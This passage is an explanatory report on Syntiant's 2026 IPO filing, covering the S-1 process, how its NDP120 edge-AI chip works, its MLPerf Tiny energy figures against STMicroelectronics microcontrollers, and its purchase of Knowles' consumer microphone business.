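# Syntiant's 2026 filing for a US stock market listing

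## What did Syntiant file on 6 July 2026?

On 6 July 2026 Syntiant, a company in Irvine, California, that sells low-power AI chips and microphones, filed with US regulators for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It plans to list the shares on the Nasdaq under the symbol SYTN. The listing is still a proposal. On 6 October the *Syntiant* page of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, showed the offering's status as "Filed", with no price, and on 24 November Quartr's *Syntiant (SYTN) investor relations material* still listed the company as private.

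Four people founded Syntiant in 2017. BriefGlance's *Syntiant Corp*, a machine-written profile, lists them as Kurt Busch, Jeremy Holleman, Pieter Vorenkamp and Steph Bailey. Busch is still chief executive. The company began with voice. Arm's *Syntiant*, an account in Syntiant's own words, traces the idea to Busch watching a young child talk to an iPad. By January 2021 Syntiant had released two chips and shipped more than 10 million units.

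Syntiant's business changed in December 2024, when it bought the consumer microphone business of Knowles, a maker of audio parts. The purchase brought factories in China and Malaysia and about 1,200 employees, according to Blackwood's *Syntiant files for edge AI IPO*. The acquired business makes MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems) microphones, which have moving parts etched in silicon. Costelloe's *AI Chipmaker Syntiant Eyes $300M IPO* (2026) reports that Syntiant had 1,490 employees in June, only 43 of them in Orange County, where it has its headquarters. Syntiant also sells AI models and software tools for building them. Customers put its products into phones, earbuds, smart speakers, cars and industrial equipment, and most of its revenue comes from the sensors, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chip designer Syntiant files for an estimated $300 million IPO* (2026).

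Syntiant's chips do inference, which means running a trained AI model on new data. Training, which builds the model, happens earlier and usually on much bigger machines. Inference is called edge AI when it runs on the device that collects the data instead of in a data centre. For example, the StepX Neo, a phone that the Shanghai company StepFun released in October 2026, has six Syntiant microphones that feed a Syntiant chip, the NDP120. NDP stands for neural decision processor, Syntiant's name for its low-power chips. The chip listens all the time and wakes the phone's main processor only when a sound needs more processing, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Syntiant brings always-on AI to StepX Neo* (2026). The Next Web's *Syntiant files for a US IPO* (2026) lists the benefits of edge AI as lower power use, faster responses and fewer of the privacy concerns that come with streaming audio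 to a distant server.

In the filing, Syntiant prefers the term "physical AI". Stock Analysis' *Syntiant Corp. (SYTN)* reproduces the definition as "on-device sensing and neural inference" that lets devices perceive and respond to the world around them. As recently as January, Syntiant (2026) described itself as a provider of "embodied AI", in a release that also carried the older slogan "Making Edge AI a Reality". Readers can usually take physical AI to mean edge AI plus the sensor that supplies its data.

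### From draft to first trade

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it offers shares to the US public, according to Deloitte's guide to IPOs. For an ordinary IPO by a US company, this document is Form S-1. The public filing that makes the news comes somewhere in the middle of the IPO process.

Syntiant had been preparing investors for some time. In April 2025, a company release about an award for Busch, the chief executive, quoted him on "a clear path to an IPO" (Syntiant, 2025). In January 2026, Busch and the finance chief, Ron Shelton, were due to present and offer investors private meetings at a conference run by Needham, one of the investment banks now working on the deal. A month later, Syntiant (2026) announced similar meetings around Shelton's appearance at a forum run by the research firm Bernstein.

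The formal process starts with a confidential draft. A company may send a draft registration statement to the SEC's staff, who comment on it, and the company then revises it. Syntiant submitted its draft on 27 April 2026, according to Renaissance Capital, and filed publicly ten weeks later. That interval seems ordinary, judging by BETA Technologies' *SEC filings*. BETA submitted its first draft on 14 July 2025, amended it in August and September, and filed publicly on 29 September, eleven weeks after the first draft. Confidentiality lets a company answer awkward questions about its accounts, or drop the plan, without competitors and customers seeing.

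Syntiant filed its public S-1 on 6 July 2026. Anyone can read the document on EDGAR, the SEC's online database, and the company keeps amending it until the sale. Amendment No. 1 followed on 13 July. Quartr's *Syntiant (SYTN) Registration filing summary* (2026) for that date covers the directors, the law firms (Latham & Watkins and Davis Polk & Wardwell) and an underwriting agreement still to come. It includes no new financial results, so the amendment appears to be administrative. The only timing given is the standard wording that the offering will start as soon as practicable after the SEC declares the registration effective.

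Syntiant must have amended the S-1 at least once more between 13 July and 24 November. Quartr's page of 24 November doesn't date the update, but it has results for the six months to 30 June, which Syntiant could hardly have had ready by 13 July. Figures in a registration statement go out of date, and a company that wants to be able to sell shares in the autumn has to replace its spring results with newer ones. Syntiant evidently still wanted to be able to do so. In July it had said that it might use some of the proceeds to repay debt, and the later version specifically listed repayment of a "2024 Seller Note", presumably a debt left over from the Knowles purchase.

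The record of Syntiant's own steps ends there. The remaining steps are easiest to follow in the case of Ambiq Micro, a Texas company. Renaissance Capital describes both companies as designers of ultra-low-power chips "for AI computing and other applications".

Ambiq named its price range on 21 July 2025, when it proposed to sell 3.4 million shares at $22 to $25 each, which would have raised about $80 million (Renaissance Capital, 2025). After a company names a range, its executives and bankers meet large investors on a roadshow, and the banks record how many shares each investor would buy and at what price. The range can change in light of those responses. Demand for Ambiq's shares must have been good, since the cover of Ambiq Micro's *Prospectus* lists 4 million shares at $24.00, or $96 million.

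The SEC has to declare the registration statement effective before that sale can close. The SEC's *Notice of Effectiveness* (2026), an example from August 2026, gives little more than the name of the form, S-1, and the effective time, 4:00 p.m. on 19 August. The company and its banks agree the final price around the time the statement becomes effective, usually in the evening, and the shares normally start trading the next day. Buyers in the IPO pay that agreed price, while anyone who buys later pays the market price.

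There is no sign that Syntiant has set a price range, started a roadshow, received a notice of effectiveness or begun trading. A public S-1 does not commit a company to any of these steps. The AI chipmaker Cerebras filed in September 2024, never set terms and withdrew in October 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). It filed again in April 2026, and its shares were trading by the day Syntiant filed.

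### The blanks and the banks

Syntiant (2026) stated in its 6 July press release that it had not yet determined the number of shares or the price range. It gave no date for the sale and no assurance about whether or when it would happen. SiliconANGLE expected the sale later in the year (*Syntiant, which makes low-power chips for on-device AI*, 2026), but this was only a reasonable guess. The $300 million in the headlines is Renaissance Capital's estimate, and Syntiant named no sum.

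Companies routinely leave the number of shares and the price range blank in a first S-1, as Syntiant did. One early version of Cerebras's prospectus also left out the exchange and ticker symbol, which Syntiant included. Without a share count and a price, nobody could calculate Syntiant's market value in July or judge whether its shares were cheap or expensive.

Syntiant had already chosen its banks and named three as joint lead bookrunners: Citigroup, BofA Securities (the investment-banking arm of Bank of America) and UBS. A bookrunner markets the shares, collects investors' orders in a "book" and helps set the price. Needham, Stifel, Cantor and KeyBanc Capital Markets are additional bookrunners. Craig-Hallum, Rosenblatt, Roth Capital Partners and the Wolfe | Nomura Alliance are co-managers, which have a smaller, more junior role in selling the shares. Renaissance Capital calls all of these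 banks joint bookrunners, without Syntiant's distinction between the three roles.

Eleven banks is a long list for a company with $270 million in yearly revenue, but its length indicates little about the quality of the offering. Banks join such groups for the fees and the hope of later business, and they do not have to buy any shares until they sign the underwriting agreement. As of 13 July, Syntiant had not yet filed that agreement.

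### What an S-1 is worth as evidence

The company and its lawyers write the S-1 to sell shares, so a reader might reasonably ask why it deserves more trust than a press release.

One reason is that the form dictates much of the content. A company has to describe its business and its risks, say how it will use the money, publish audited accounts, and disclose its top executives' pay and its largest shareholders. The risk section tends to be very long. In a Cerebras prospectus, it starts on page 21 and the next section starts on page 78. If the risk section exceeds 15 pages, SEC rules also require a bulleted summary of the worst risks near the front, and the law firm Cooley says in its template, *Prospectus Summary*, that it always does.

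Before the sale can go ahead, the SEC's staff also check whether the document's disclosure is complete and clear, and they can delay the offering until it is. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. In its guide for companies, Cooley warns against material misstatements, misleading omissions and exaggeration. It also says that a company that breaks out its results in some detail in the prospectus should keep doing so afterwards, because investors grow suspicious when detail disappears.

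The strongest incentive for accuracy is legal. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriting banks are also liable unless they show that they checked with proper care. Someone who sues over an ordinary press release generally has to prove intent or recklessness, which is much harder. Section 11 applies to the version of the S-1 that becomes effective. Syntiant's July version had not become effective, but companies draft with the final version in mind.

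Syntiant's press release of 6 July 2026 gives no figures for revenue, losses or customers, but the S-1 it filed the same day does. Quartr's *Syntiant (SYTN) Registration filing summary* (2026) reports from the S-1 that a single customer brought in 30% of first-quarter revenue and that one line of microphones cost more to make than it sold for. Blackwood takes from the filing a gross profit of $10.6 million on revenue of $64.5 million for the first quarter of 2026. That is a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products, of 16.4%. It leaves about 16 cents from each dollar of sales to pay for research, office salaries and interest on loans.

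Some figures are also lower in the filing than in Syntiant's publicity. In 2025 the company described its Knowles purchase as a $150 million acquisition, but Blackwood, citing the filing, gives the price as $114.4 million. The Next Web repeats Syntiant's claim to have shipped more than 100 million processors, while Syntiant writes in the S-1 that its technology is in "tens of millions of devices". These figures don't necessarily conflict, since a headline price can differ from the value accountants put on a deal, and a count of chips can differ from a count of the devices that hold them. The lower figures are still safer to use because they come from a document that lawyers had to approve.

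Syntiant files as an "emerging growth company", a status that lets smaller companies disclose less in an S-1 than large ones must. The description of the market is the company's own, and so is the term "physical AI". Most people read about the filing second-hand, in accounts that can contain mistakes. Quartr's summaries are machine-made and carry a warning that AI can get things wrong. People also make mistakes, as when two different losses for the same quarter were circulating in July and The Next Web attributed the gap to minority interests, meaning outside owners' stakes in a company's subsidiaries. Blackwood instead traces it to dividends, listed in the filing, that had built up unpaid on earlier investors' preferred shares.

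## How do Syntiant's chips work, and how efficient are they?

A phone that responds to a spoken name has to process sound all day, which would drain the battery if the main processor did it. The StepX Neo uses Syntiant's NDP120 chip for this instead, which saves energy. On the industry's standard test, the NDP120 appears to need about an eighth of the energy of a good current microcontroller, a cheap general-purpose computer on a single chip. But the gap was once far wider, and it matters much more in an earbud than in a phone.

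### From a spoken word to a waking phone

Sound is a quick rise and fall in air pressure. Inside a MEMS microphone of the kind Syntiant sells, it pushes a thin diaphragm back and forth, by less than a nanometre in ordinary conversation. The diaphragm hangs a few thousandths of a millimetre from a stiff plate full of holes, and the pair form a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, is roughly

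*C* = *εA*/*d*

where *A* is the area of the diaphragm, *d* the width of the gap and *ε* a constant for air. As the diaphragm moves towards the plate, *d* shrinks and *C* rises. A small circuit in the same package holds the charge *Q* almost constant, and since the voltage equals *Q*/*C*, the voltage drops a little. It rises again when the diaphragm swings back, so the electrical signal copies the movement of the air. The circuit amplifies this signal and, in a digital microphone, also converts it into a stream of bits.

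Speech software commonly works with 16,000 measurements of the signal per second. No single measurement identifies a word, so the chip summarises them in groups, a step engineers call feature extraction. It cuts the sound into short overlapping windows and calculates how strong each range of pitches is in each window. In *Hardware Aware Training for Efficient Keyword Spotting*, Blouw, Malik and colleagues (2021) used 40-millisecond windows and started a new one every 20 milliseconds, which makes 50 summaries per second. Side by side, the summaries form a kind of picture, with time along one edge and pitch along the other.

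A small neural network then classifies the picture. Many of these networks slide small filters across it to find patterns, such as a hiss followed by a vowel, and then score each word they cover. Blouw and colleagues trained theirs to choose among twelve labels: ten keywords, silence and everything else. If the score for the wake word passes a threshold, the chip wakes the main processor. The device maker picks the threshold. Lowering it means the owner has to repeat the word less often, but it also causes more false alarms, which drain the battery.

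The NDP120 divides this work among three parts, which Jon Peddie Research lists as a small Arm controller, a Cadence audio processor and Syntiant's own neural accelerator, Core 2. An accelerator is a circuit that does one kind of calculation quickly and with little energy. The audio processor suits feature extraction, and the accelerator runs the networks. In the StepX Neo, a match can wake a Qualcomm Snapdragon processor. The phone can then run a larger AI model itself, and StepFun's servers handle tasks that are beyond that model.

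The StepX Neo has six microphones, more than a phone needs to recognise one word. Sound takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel the length of a phone, so it reaches the microphones at slightly different times. Software can use these differences to favour a voice from one direction over noise from others, a technique called beamforming. Syntiant (2025) mentions beamforming among the jobs the NDP120 can do alongside wake-word detection.

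### Why moving data costs energy

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying an input by a parameter (a number set by training) and adding the result to a running total, many times over. In a modern chip, each of these steps takes only picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, according to Capogrosso, Bonazzi and Magno (2026) in *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors*. But the chip also has to fetch the input and the parameter, and sending a bit along a wire requires charging or discharging the wire. Longer wires take more charge, so fetching a parameter from a separate memory chip can use far more energy than the calculation itself. Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025), in *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, call such transfers a dominant source of energy consumption.

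Radio transmission uses even more energy, which Capogrosso and colleagues put at nanojoules to microjoules per bit. Uncompressed speech, at 16,000 measurements per second and 16 bits each, produces 256,000 bits per second. Sending it to a server all day would therefore take between a quarter of a milliwatt and a quarter of a watt. Even the low end of that range is close to what the NDP120 needs to look for a wake word itself.

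A neural accelerator saves energy by keeping numbers in nearby memory and reusing them. In one scheme that Fanariotis and colleagues describe, the chip fetches a parameter once, holds it there and applies it to a stream of inputs. The core of an ordinary microcontroller generally fetches an instruction, fetches the numbers, does one or two multiplications, stores the result and then repeats the cycle.

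The NDP120's accelerator has about 1 MB of memory, with 896 KB for parameters and 128 KB for the data passing through. A network that fits in this space doesn't need a separate memory chip. To save space, developers can store each parameter in 8, 4, 2 or even 1 bit, though using fewer bits usually causes some loss of accuracy. Jon Peddie Research gives the chip's capacity as more than 7 million parameters, but 896 KB is only 7.3 million bits, so that figure must be for 1-bit parameters. At 8 bits, a common choice, the limit is about 900,000 parameters. That is still plenty for wake words, since the keyword network in the industry's standard test has 38,600 parameters and would fill about 4% of the parameter memory.

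The chip can also run networks in a chain. For example, a tiny network might check whether anyone is speaking, and a larger one might look for the wake word only when someone is. In a quiet room, the larger network would hardly ever run. Syntiant reports that always-on voice detection uses less than 500 microwatts (half a thousandth of a watt) in some configurations.

The newer NDP250 is a faster chip for heavier work, including processing camera images. It uses Core 3, the successor to the NDP120's accelerator. Syntiant (2024) planned to demonstrate Core 3 at a conference in April 2024, and by September 2025 the company was sending samples to customers. Capogrosso and colleagues list the NDP250 at 30 billion operations per second, nearly five times the 6.4 billion that Jon Peddie Research gives for the NDP120. They also list its power as 100 milliwatts, about 200 times the NDP120's always-on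 figure, though the 100 milliwatts is probably the chip's draw at or near full speed. The NDP250 lets Syntiant compete for more demanding jobs, but there is no published evidence that it uses less energy than the NDP120 on the same tasks.

### The MLPerf Tiny benchmark

A chip company can make almost any product look efficient by choosing which network to run, what clock speed to use and which parts of the chip to measure. MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, limits these choices. More than 50 organisations worked on it, according to *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021). Its first four tasks were spotting keywords, deciding whether a picture contains a person, sorting small pictures into ten classes, and detecting faults from the sound of a toy car. In the "closed" division, entrants must run a network mathematically equivalent to the reference model and reach a set accuracy,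 which is 90% for keyword spotting, according to MLCommons.

*Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (Bartoli, Veronesi and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers measure a chip's speed and energy use. For speed, they run a network for at least ten seconds and count the inferences, do this five times, and report the median. The energy test is similar, except that a meter supplies the chip's power and measures it. Bartoli and colleagues object that this measurement combines the energy used to load data and handle results with the energy used to run the network. The meter also doesn't measure the energy used by the rest of the device.

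A more serious problem for always-on chips was that a separate computer did the feature extraction in the original tasks, and the energy test did not reflect how real devices alternate between work and rest. Version 1.3, published in September 2025, added a more realistic test. The test equipment plays 20 minutes of noisy audio in which the word "Marvin" occurs 50 times. The chip has to extract the features itself and respond within a second of the end of the word. The equipment records the chip's power and its duty cycle, which is the share of time the processor is busy.

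The pass mark is lenient. The test allows eight misses and eight false alarms, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page. That works out to 24 false alarms an hour, which would soon annoy a phone's owner, although the recording is noisier than most homes. A commercial product probably needs a more accurate network than the test requires, and that network may use more energy.

Syntiant announced that the NDP120 had the lowest energy per inference and the highest throughput in the new test, and that the chip was busy only about 2% of the time. The announcement included no figures in microjoules or milliseconds, but Syntiant published such figures for the previous round, version 1.2, in April 2024. The NDP120's best keyword result in that round was 31.5 microjoules per inference, with a latency (the time one inference takes) of 4.4 milliseconds.

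The clearest rival figure from version 1.3 comes from STMicroelectronics (ST), a large European maker of microcontrollers, but it appears to be wrong. ST's *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025) reports that its STM32U3 chip runs over 48 keyword inferences per second while drawing "only 245mW". The chip can't draw nearly that much. CNX Software's *STMicro STM32U3 ultra-low-power Cortex-M33 MCU* (2025) lists its rated current as 16 microamps per megahertz at 3.3 volts. That works out to about 5 milliwatts at its full speed of 96 MHz. ST most likely meant 245 microjoules per inference, which would imply about 12 milliwatts during the test, above the rating but believable.

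An older Syntiant claim supports this reading. In 2022, Syntiant reported 35.29 microjoules for the NDP120 and a 17-fold lead over every other entry, which puts the best rival at about 600 microjoules. That is close to the roughly 610 microjoules the STM32U5 would need, based on ST's claim that its successor, the STM32U3, uses 2.5 times less energy.

For contrast, the table includes a faster and hungrier microcontroller, the STM32H735. STMicroelectronics measured that one itself, without verification by MLCommons.

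| Chip running the MLPerf keyword network | Energy per inference | Latency | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDP120, low-energy setting (0.9 V, 30.7 MHz) | 31.5 µJ | 4.4 ms | Syntiant, v1.2 |
| NDP120, fast setting (1.1 V, 98.7 MHz) | 43.8 µJ | 1.5 ms | Syntiant, v1.2 |
| STM32U3 | 245 µJ (probable reading) | about 21 ms | STMicroelectronics, v1.3 |
| STM32H735 | 2,590 µJ | 8.16 ms | STMicroelectronics, unverified |

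At its low-energy setting, the NDP120 finishes an inference in about 135,000 clock cycles. The STM32U3 takes about 2 million if it runs at full speed. Much of the difference comes from the ability of the NDP120's accelerator to do many multiplications at once.

Lower voltage also saves energy, because the energy needed to switch a circuit rises with the square of the voltage. Going from 1.1 to 0.9 volts should cut the NDP120's energy use by a third, from 43.8 microjoules to about 29, and Syntiant measured 31.5. The STM32U3 benefits too, as its core typically runs at 0.75 volts, according to STMicroelectronics' *STM32U3B5/C5 with 2 MB of Flash and HSP*. It uses only about a tenth of the STM32H735's energy, although it takes more than twice as long. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) similarly found that, among other ordinary microcontrollers, the fastest used the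 most energy and the slowest did the most work per watt.

Syntiant advertises "10–100x better energy efficiency" than traditional microcontrollers. On the keyword task, the NDP120 is about 82 times as energy-efficient as the STM32H735, 19 times as efficient as the STM32U5 and 8 times as efficient as the STM32U3. The claim is fair for older or faster microcontrollers but slightly overstated for the best low-power one, the STM32U3.

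The lead has also shrunk over time. Syntiant's *Is That Your Standby Power?* (2021) put the NDP120 at around 60 microjoules and the one other published microcontroller result at over 7,300, a ratio of about 120. The ratio was 17 a year later and is about 8 now. The NDP120 has improved in the meantime, but ordinary microcontrollers have improved much more. (Jon Peddie Research still gave the 60-microjoule figure in October 2026, which is nearly double the later result.)

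When Syntiant announces the lowest energy use in a benchmark round, it has beaten very few competitors, because few companies take part and measuring energy is optional. MLCommons (2023) counted 159 results from ten submitters in June 2023. By September 2025, MLCommons (2025) had 70 results from four submitters: Qualcomm, ST, Syntiant and an individual, Kai Jiang. Of those 70 results, 27 included energy measurements. In the April 2024 round, only ST and Syntiant gave energy figures, according to *MLCommons Releases Latest MLPerf Tiny Benchmark Results for On-Device TinyML*.

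Jeremy Holleman, a co-founder of Syntiant and its chief scientist, is one of the two chairs of the benchmark's working group, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Tiny* page. This is only a weak reason to distrust the results, since competitors take part and the rules are public. However, the tasks closely match Syntiant's business. The benchmark's networks typically take up less than 100 KB, which suits a chip with 1 MB of neural memory, and a lead on them may not carry over to larger networks.

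### What the difference means for a battery

Energy per inference becomes useful to a buyer once it is converted into power:

power = energy per inference × inferences per second

If a device checks for its wake word ten times per second, the NDP120 uses 315 microwatts (31.5 microjoules per check × 10 checks per second) and the STM32U3 uses 2,450 microwatts. A CR2032, a common coin cell, stores about 675 milliwatt-hours, enough to power the NDP120 for about 89 days or the STM32U3 for about 11 days.

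These figures exclude the power used by the microphone, feature extraction, the idle chip and everything that happens after a match. If those added 1 milliwatt to each device, the coin cell would last about 21 days with the NDP120 and 8 with the STM32U3, reducing the NDP120's advantage from eightfold to less than threefold. Every real device has some overhead, but the amount depends on the product.

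Some researchers have tried to measure more than the neural network alone. *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (2025) also counted feature extraction on three ST microcontrollers, and *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) measured the energy use of whole boards. Whole-board figures are only loosely comparable with MLPerf results, so it is hard to check Syntiant's lead against outside measurements.

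In a phone, the choice between the two chips hardly affects the battery. Over a full day, the STM32U3 would use about 0.3% of a typical phone battery, which holds about 19 watt-hours, and the NDP120 would use about 0.04%. The large saving comes from letting the main processor sleep, which either chip allows. If keeping that processor awake took 300 milliwatts, a plausible figure, a day of listening would use over a third of the battery. Syntiant's extra efficiency matters more in earbuds, sensors and other devices with tiny batteries, or when a phone runs several networks at once.

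### Could an ordinary chip do the job?

Blouw and colleagues, most of whom worked at the company Applied Brain Research, argued that a better network might remove the need for a specialized chip. Their keyword-detection network used about a twelfth as much memory as the one Syntiant had used, and was more accurate (95.9% against 94%). On an ordinary Arm Cortex-M4F core, it needed 17.24 million clock cycles to process one second of audio. Arm rates the core at 12.26 microwatts per megahertz, so they estimated that it would use 212 microwatts. For Syntiant's NDP10x, an earlier generation of chip, they multiplied Syntiant's own figure of 3.4 microjoules per window by 50 windows per second and got 170 microwatts, which means the ordinary core would use about 25% more power.

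This comparison favors the ordinary core because Arm's rating covers the core alone, while a working microcontroller also has to power its memory and other circuits. The STM32U3's rating works out at about 53 microwatts per megahertz, more than four times as much. At that rate the same network would use about 900 microwatts, over five times Syntiant's figure, although a newer core might need fewer cycles. Blouw and colleagues were also promoting a rival design, which they had not built. Their figure for its power, just under 9 microwatts, came from a computer model.

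A smaller network can save as much energy as a better chip. Syntiant can benefit from this too, because the NDP120 runs several common types of network and its customers can choose small ones. But as recognition uses less energy, the microphone and idle circuits account for more of the total. This is a problem for Syntiant because a specialized chip doesn't reduce the energy the microphone uses.

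Special hardware also tends to help most with larger networks. Fanariotis and colleagues ran the same networks on one chip, Alif Semiconductor's Ensemble E7, with and without its accelerator. The accelerator cut the energy per inference by a factor of 143 for TinyYolo, which finds objects in pictures, and by a factor of about 13 for a small picture classifier. For the smallest network, a 22 KB model that reads handwritten digits, it raised the energy by half because it sat idle about 95% of the time. The MLPerf keyword network, at roughly 39 KB, is closer in size to the digit reader than to the picture classifier. The NDP120 evidently handles tiny networks better than Alif's accelerator handled that one, but wake-word detection is still among the jobs where an accelerator helps least.

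The STM32U3, which has a Cortex-M33 core, manages 48 keyword inferences per second, several times what most products need. In their review of edge processors, Capogrosso and colleagues take the opposite view to Blouw's and call older cores such as the Cortex-M4 and Cortex-M33 unsuitable for sustained inference on a device. That is too sweeping for wake words, but it makes more sense for the task they tested, outlining objects in pictures, which took 336 million multiply-and-add steps per picture.

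They ran that job on three specialised chips, none of them Syntiant's. ST's STM32N6 and Sony's IMX500, which has its processor built into an image sensor, both took about 14 milliseconds per picture. The STM32N6 drew 0.8 to 1.2 watts, or at least 11 millijoules per picture, while the IMX500 used about a quarter of a millijoule, so having an accelerator does not guarantee low energy use. The result also gives some support to processing data close to the sensor, although the IMX500's processor is much closer to its sensor than an NDP120 is to the separate microphones in a phone.

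The review's table of published specifications seems an unreliable guide to the NDP250's efficiency. It ranks the chip fifth from the bottom among 29 entries for operations per watt, with a tenth of the STM32N6's score. But it lists the STM32N6 at 0.2 watts, a fraction of the power measured in the same review. It also lists Syntiant's old NDP101 as over 30 times faster than the later NDP200, which is hard to believe. To judge the NDP250's efficiency, buyers will need measurements of it and other chips on the same task, like those that exist for the NDP120.

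Ordinary microcontrollers are also becoming more efficient. In 2026 ST added a signal-processing accelerator to new versions of the STM32U3. CNX Software's *STM32U3B5/C5 ultra-low-power MCU features 640 KB RAM, 2 MB Flash* (2026) reports ST's claim that these are nine times as power-efficient as the STM32U5. The plain STM32U3 was 2.5 times as efficient as the STM32U5. If both ratios hold for the keyword network, the new version needs about 70 microjoules, a little over twice the NDP120's figure. This is a rough estimate based on a manufacturer's claims, but if it is about right, a company that needs a microcontroller anyway has little reason to add a second chip just for a wake word.

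### The main competitors

ST may be the most direct threat at the low end, since it can offer wake-word detection as one feature of a microcontroller that a customer already uses. Alif Semiconductor and Ambiq, which also make low-power microcontrollers, compete in a similar way. Alif markets its E1 series for always-on keyword spotting, with an accelerator that can do up to 46 billion operations per second, about seven times the NDP120's peak. Ambiq's Apollo510 saves energy by running at very low voltages. A higher peak speed matters little for wake words, because the NDP120 is already fast enough for them, but it gives customers room for larger networks.

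Qualcomm competes by building a low-power section for always-on sensing into its Snapdragon phone processors, so a phone maker can get wake-word detection without buying another chip. StepFun still put an NDP120 next to a Snapdragon, so it evidently saw some benefit in the extra chip. But one phone from a newcomer to the business is weak evidence of what Samsung or Xiaomi would do.

Ambarella, a Californian company, designs video-processing chips for security cameras, cars and drones. Many of its chips draw watts of power, far too much for an earbud, so it competes more with the NDP250 than with the NDP120. In China, NationalChip combines a neural engine with audio processors for smart appliances and voice control (Peddie, 2026, *NationalChip scales low-power voice AI silicon*). Such competition could matter to Syntiant even if the Chinese chips use somewhat more energy, because a washing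 machine plugs into the wall and its maker cares more about price.

Syntiant can offer customers the microphone, the chip and the trained network together, tuned to one another. Most of these competitors don't make microphones, although ST does.

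## Why did a chip designer buy a microphone maker?

Nearly every NDP that Syntiant sold sat beside a microphone, and Blackwood reports that this led the company to buy Knowles' consumer microphone business. The reasoning is sensible, but there is still little evidence that customers buy more Syntiant chips because they can get the microphone from the same supplier. The purchase also changed Syntiant's business, which now depends mainly on selling more than a billion very cheap parts a year.

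### The deal

In September 2023 Knowles announced a review of "strategic alternatives" for its consumer microphone business, the usual phrase for a business that may be for sale. On 18 September 2024 it agreed to sell the business, which makes SiSonic microphones, to Syntiant. Busch, Syntiant's chief executive, predicted that "almost every microphone of the future will be AI-enabled", in an announcement republished by EvoNexus (2024), a startup incubator that Syntiant had passed through.

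Syntiant bought a microphone business with about twenty times its own revenue. In 2024, Syntiant's revenue was $13.6 million, according to Quartr, while the microphone business took in $269.3 million.

Syntiant agreed to pay about $70 million in cash and $80 million in new preferred shares, which typically get paid before common shares, according to the *Form 8-K* (2024) that Knowles filed with the SEC after signing. Knowles therefore took more than half of the price in private-company stock that it could not easily sell. That suggests either that it had some faith in Syntiant or that few buyers had cash.

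The sale closed on 27 December 2024, four days before a deadline after which either side could have cancelled it, unless the deadline was extended. The companies announced the closing on 30 December, and many accounts use that date.

Syntiant needed a lot of outside money to pay Knowles and still have the required $40 million in cash after the closing. Syntiant (2024) named the investment firm Boardman Bay and Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund, Khazanah Nasional, as equity providers, and the lender Structural Capital arranged the debt. Syntiant also sold preferred shares to Intel Capital, Microsoft and others in a round that ran from December 2024 to March 2026.

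Even so, Syntiant fell short of the $40 million. Knowles had promised to lend up to $15 million in that case, and Knowles' *Form 8-K* (2024) for the closing shows that it lent $6.4 million. This loan is almost certainly the "2024 Seller Note" that Syntiant now wants to repay with money from the IPO. Its interest rate rose to 13% six months after the closing.

Khazanah had its own reasons for joining. Its managing director, Amirul Feisal Wan Zahir, spoke of helping Malaysia advance in chips and advanced manufacturing. Syntiant's *Company News and Information* page also connects the investment to a planned AI research centre there.

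### Why $150 million became $114.4 million

Blackwood gives no breakdown of the $114.4 million in the S-1, but the seller's accounts explain part of the gap between that figure and the announced price. Knowles' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of $141.9 million, made up of $63.6 million in cash, Syntiant shares with a fair value of $77.2 million, and $1.1 million for estimated price adjustments. The cash was below $70 million because the contract allowed deductions for debt, working capital and any shortfall in inventory.

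Knowles also gave Syntiant a credit of up to $13.5 million towards the cost of separating the business from the rest of Knowles. Knowles recorded the credit as a liability and did not deduct it from the price, but a buyer could reasonably treat it as a discount, which would bring the price down to $128.4 million. The business also came with $5.6 million of cash, and subtracting that leaves $122.8 million.

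The last $8.4 million could come from the preferred shares. They have no market price, so Syntiant's accountants may have valued them lower than Knowles' accountants did. This is a reconstruction, and Syntiant may have calculated its figure differently. Depending on the figure used, Syntiant paid only 42 to 56 cents per dollar of the business's 2024 revenue.

### Why Knowles wanted to sell

The microphone business's results, which Knowles published with the closing notice and in its 2025 report, help explain the low price.

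| Year | Revenue | Cost of goods sold | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $435.7 million | $271.9 million | $65.7 million |
| 2022 | $291.9 million | $210.0 million | $52.4 million |
| 2023 | $256.2 million | $189.0 million | $46.1 million |
| 2024 | $269.3 million | $195.7 million | $38.1 million |

Revenue fell by 41% in two years. The end of the pandemic electronics boom probably explains much of the drop, but sales had barely recovered by 2024. The business made an operating profit of $7.7 million in 2023, and that included a $10 million gain from selling equipment.

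Consumer microphones also took a lot of engineering. In 2023 Knowles spent $46.1 million on research and development for them, compared with $32.4 million for all the businesses it kept, which had much higher sales.

Knowles still makes microphones for hearing aids, a very different business from consumer microphones. The division that sells them, along with tiny speakers, had an operating profit of $92.5 million in 2025 on revenue of $264.3 million, which was close to the revenue from consumer microphones. Knowles names one primary competitor for that division, the hearing-aid supplier Sonion. Medical device makers are also presumably less inclined than phone makers to bargain hard over price.

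When the companies announced the deal, Knowles' chief executive, Jeffrey Niew, said it also let Knowles protect the intellectual property of its hearing business (MergerLinks, 2024). Under the agreement, Syntiant got licences to some of Knowles' intellectual property. The sale also reduced Knowles' exposure to China, according to Quartr's *Knowles (KN) Q4 2024 earnings summary*.

Knowles wrote off $470.9 million of goodwill on its microphone business in 2022 and another $262.5 million in 2024. Goodwill is the amount a buyer paid for a business above the value of its identifiable assets, and writing it off means the business is worth less than its recorded value. Together, the write-offs were nearly five times what Syntiant agreed to pay for the business.

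The purchase could still make sense for Syntiant. The microphone business held back Knowles, which had better uses for its money, but it can be worth owning at a price of half a year's sales. Syntiant's plan, however, depends on doing something with these microphones that Knowles couldn't.

### Do customers buy the pair?

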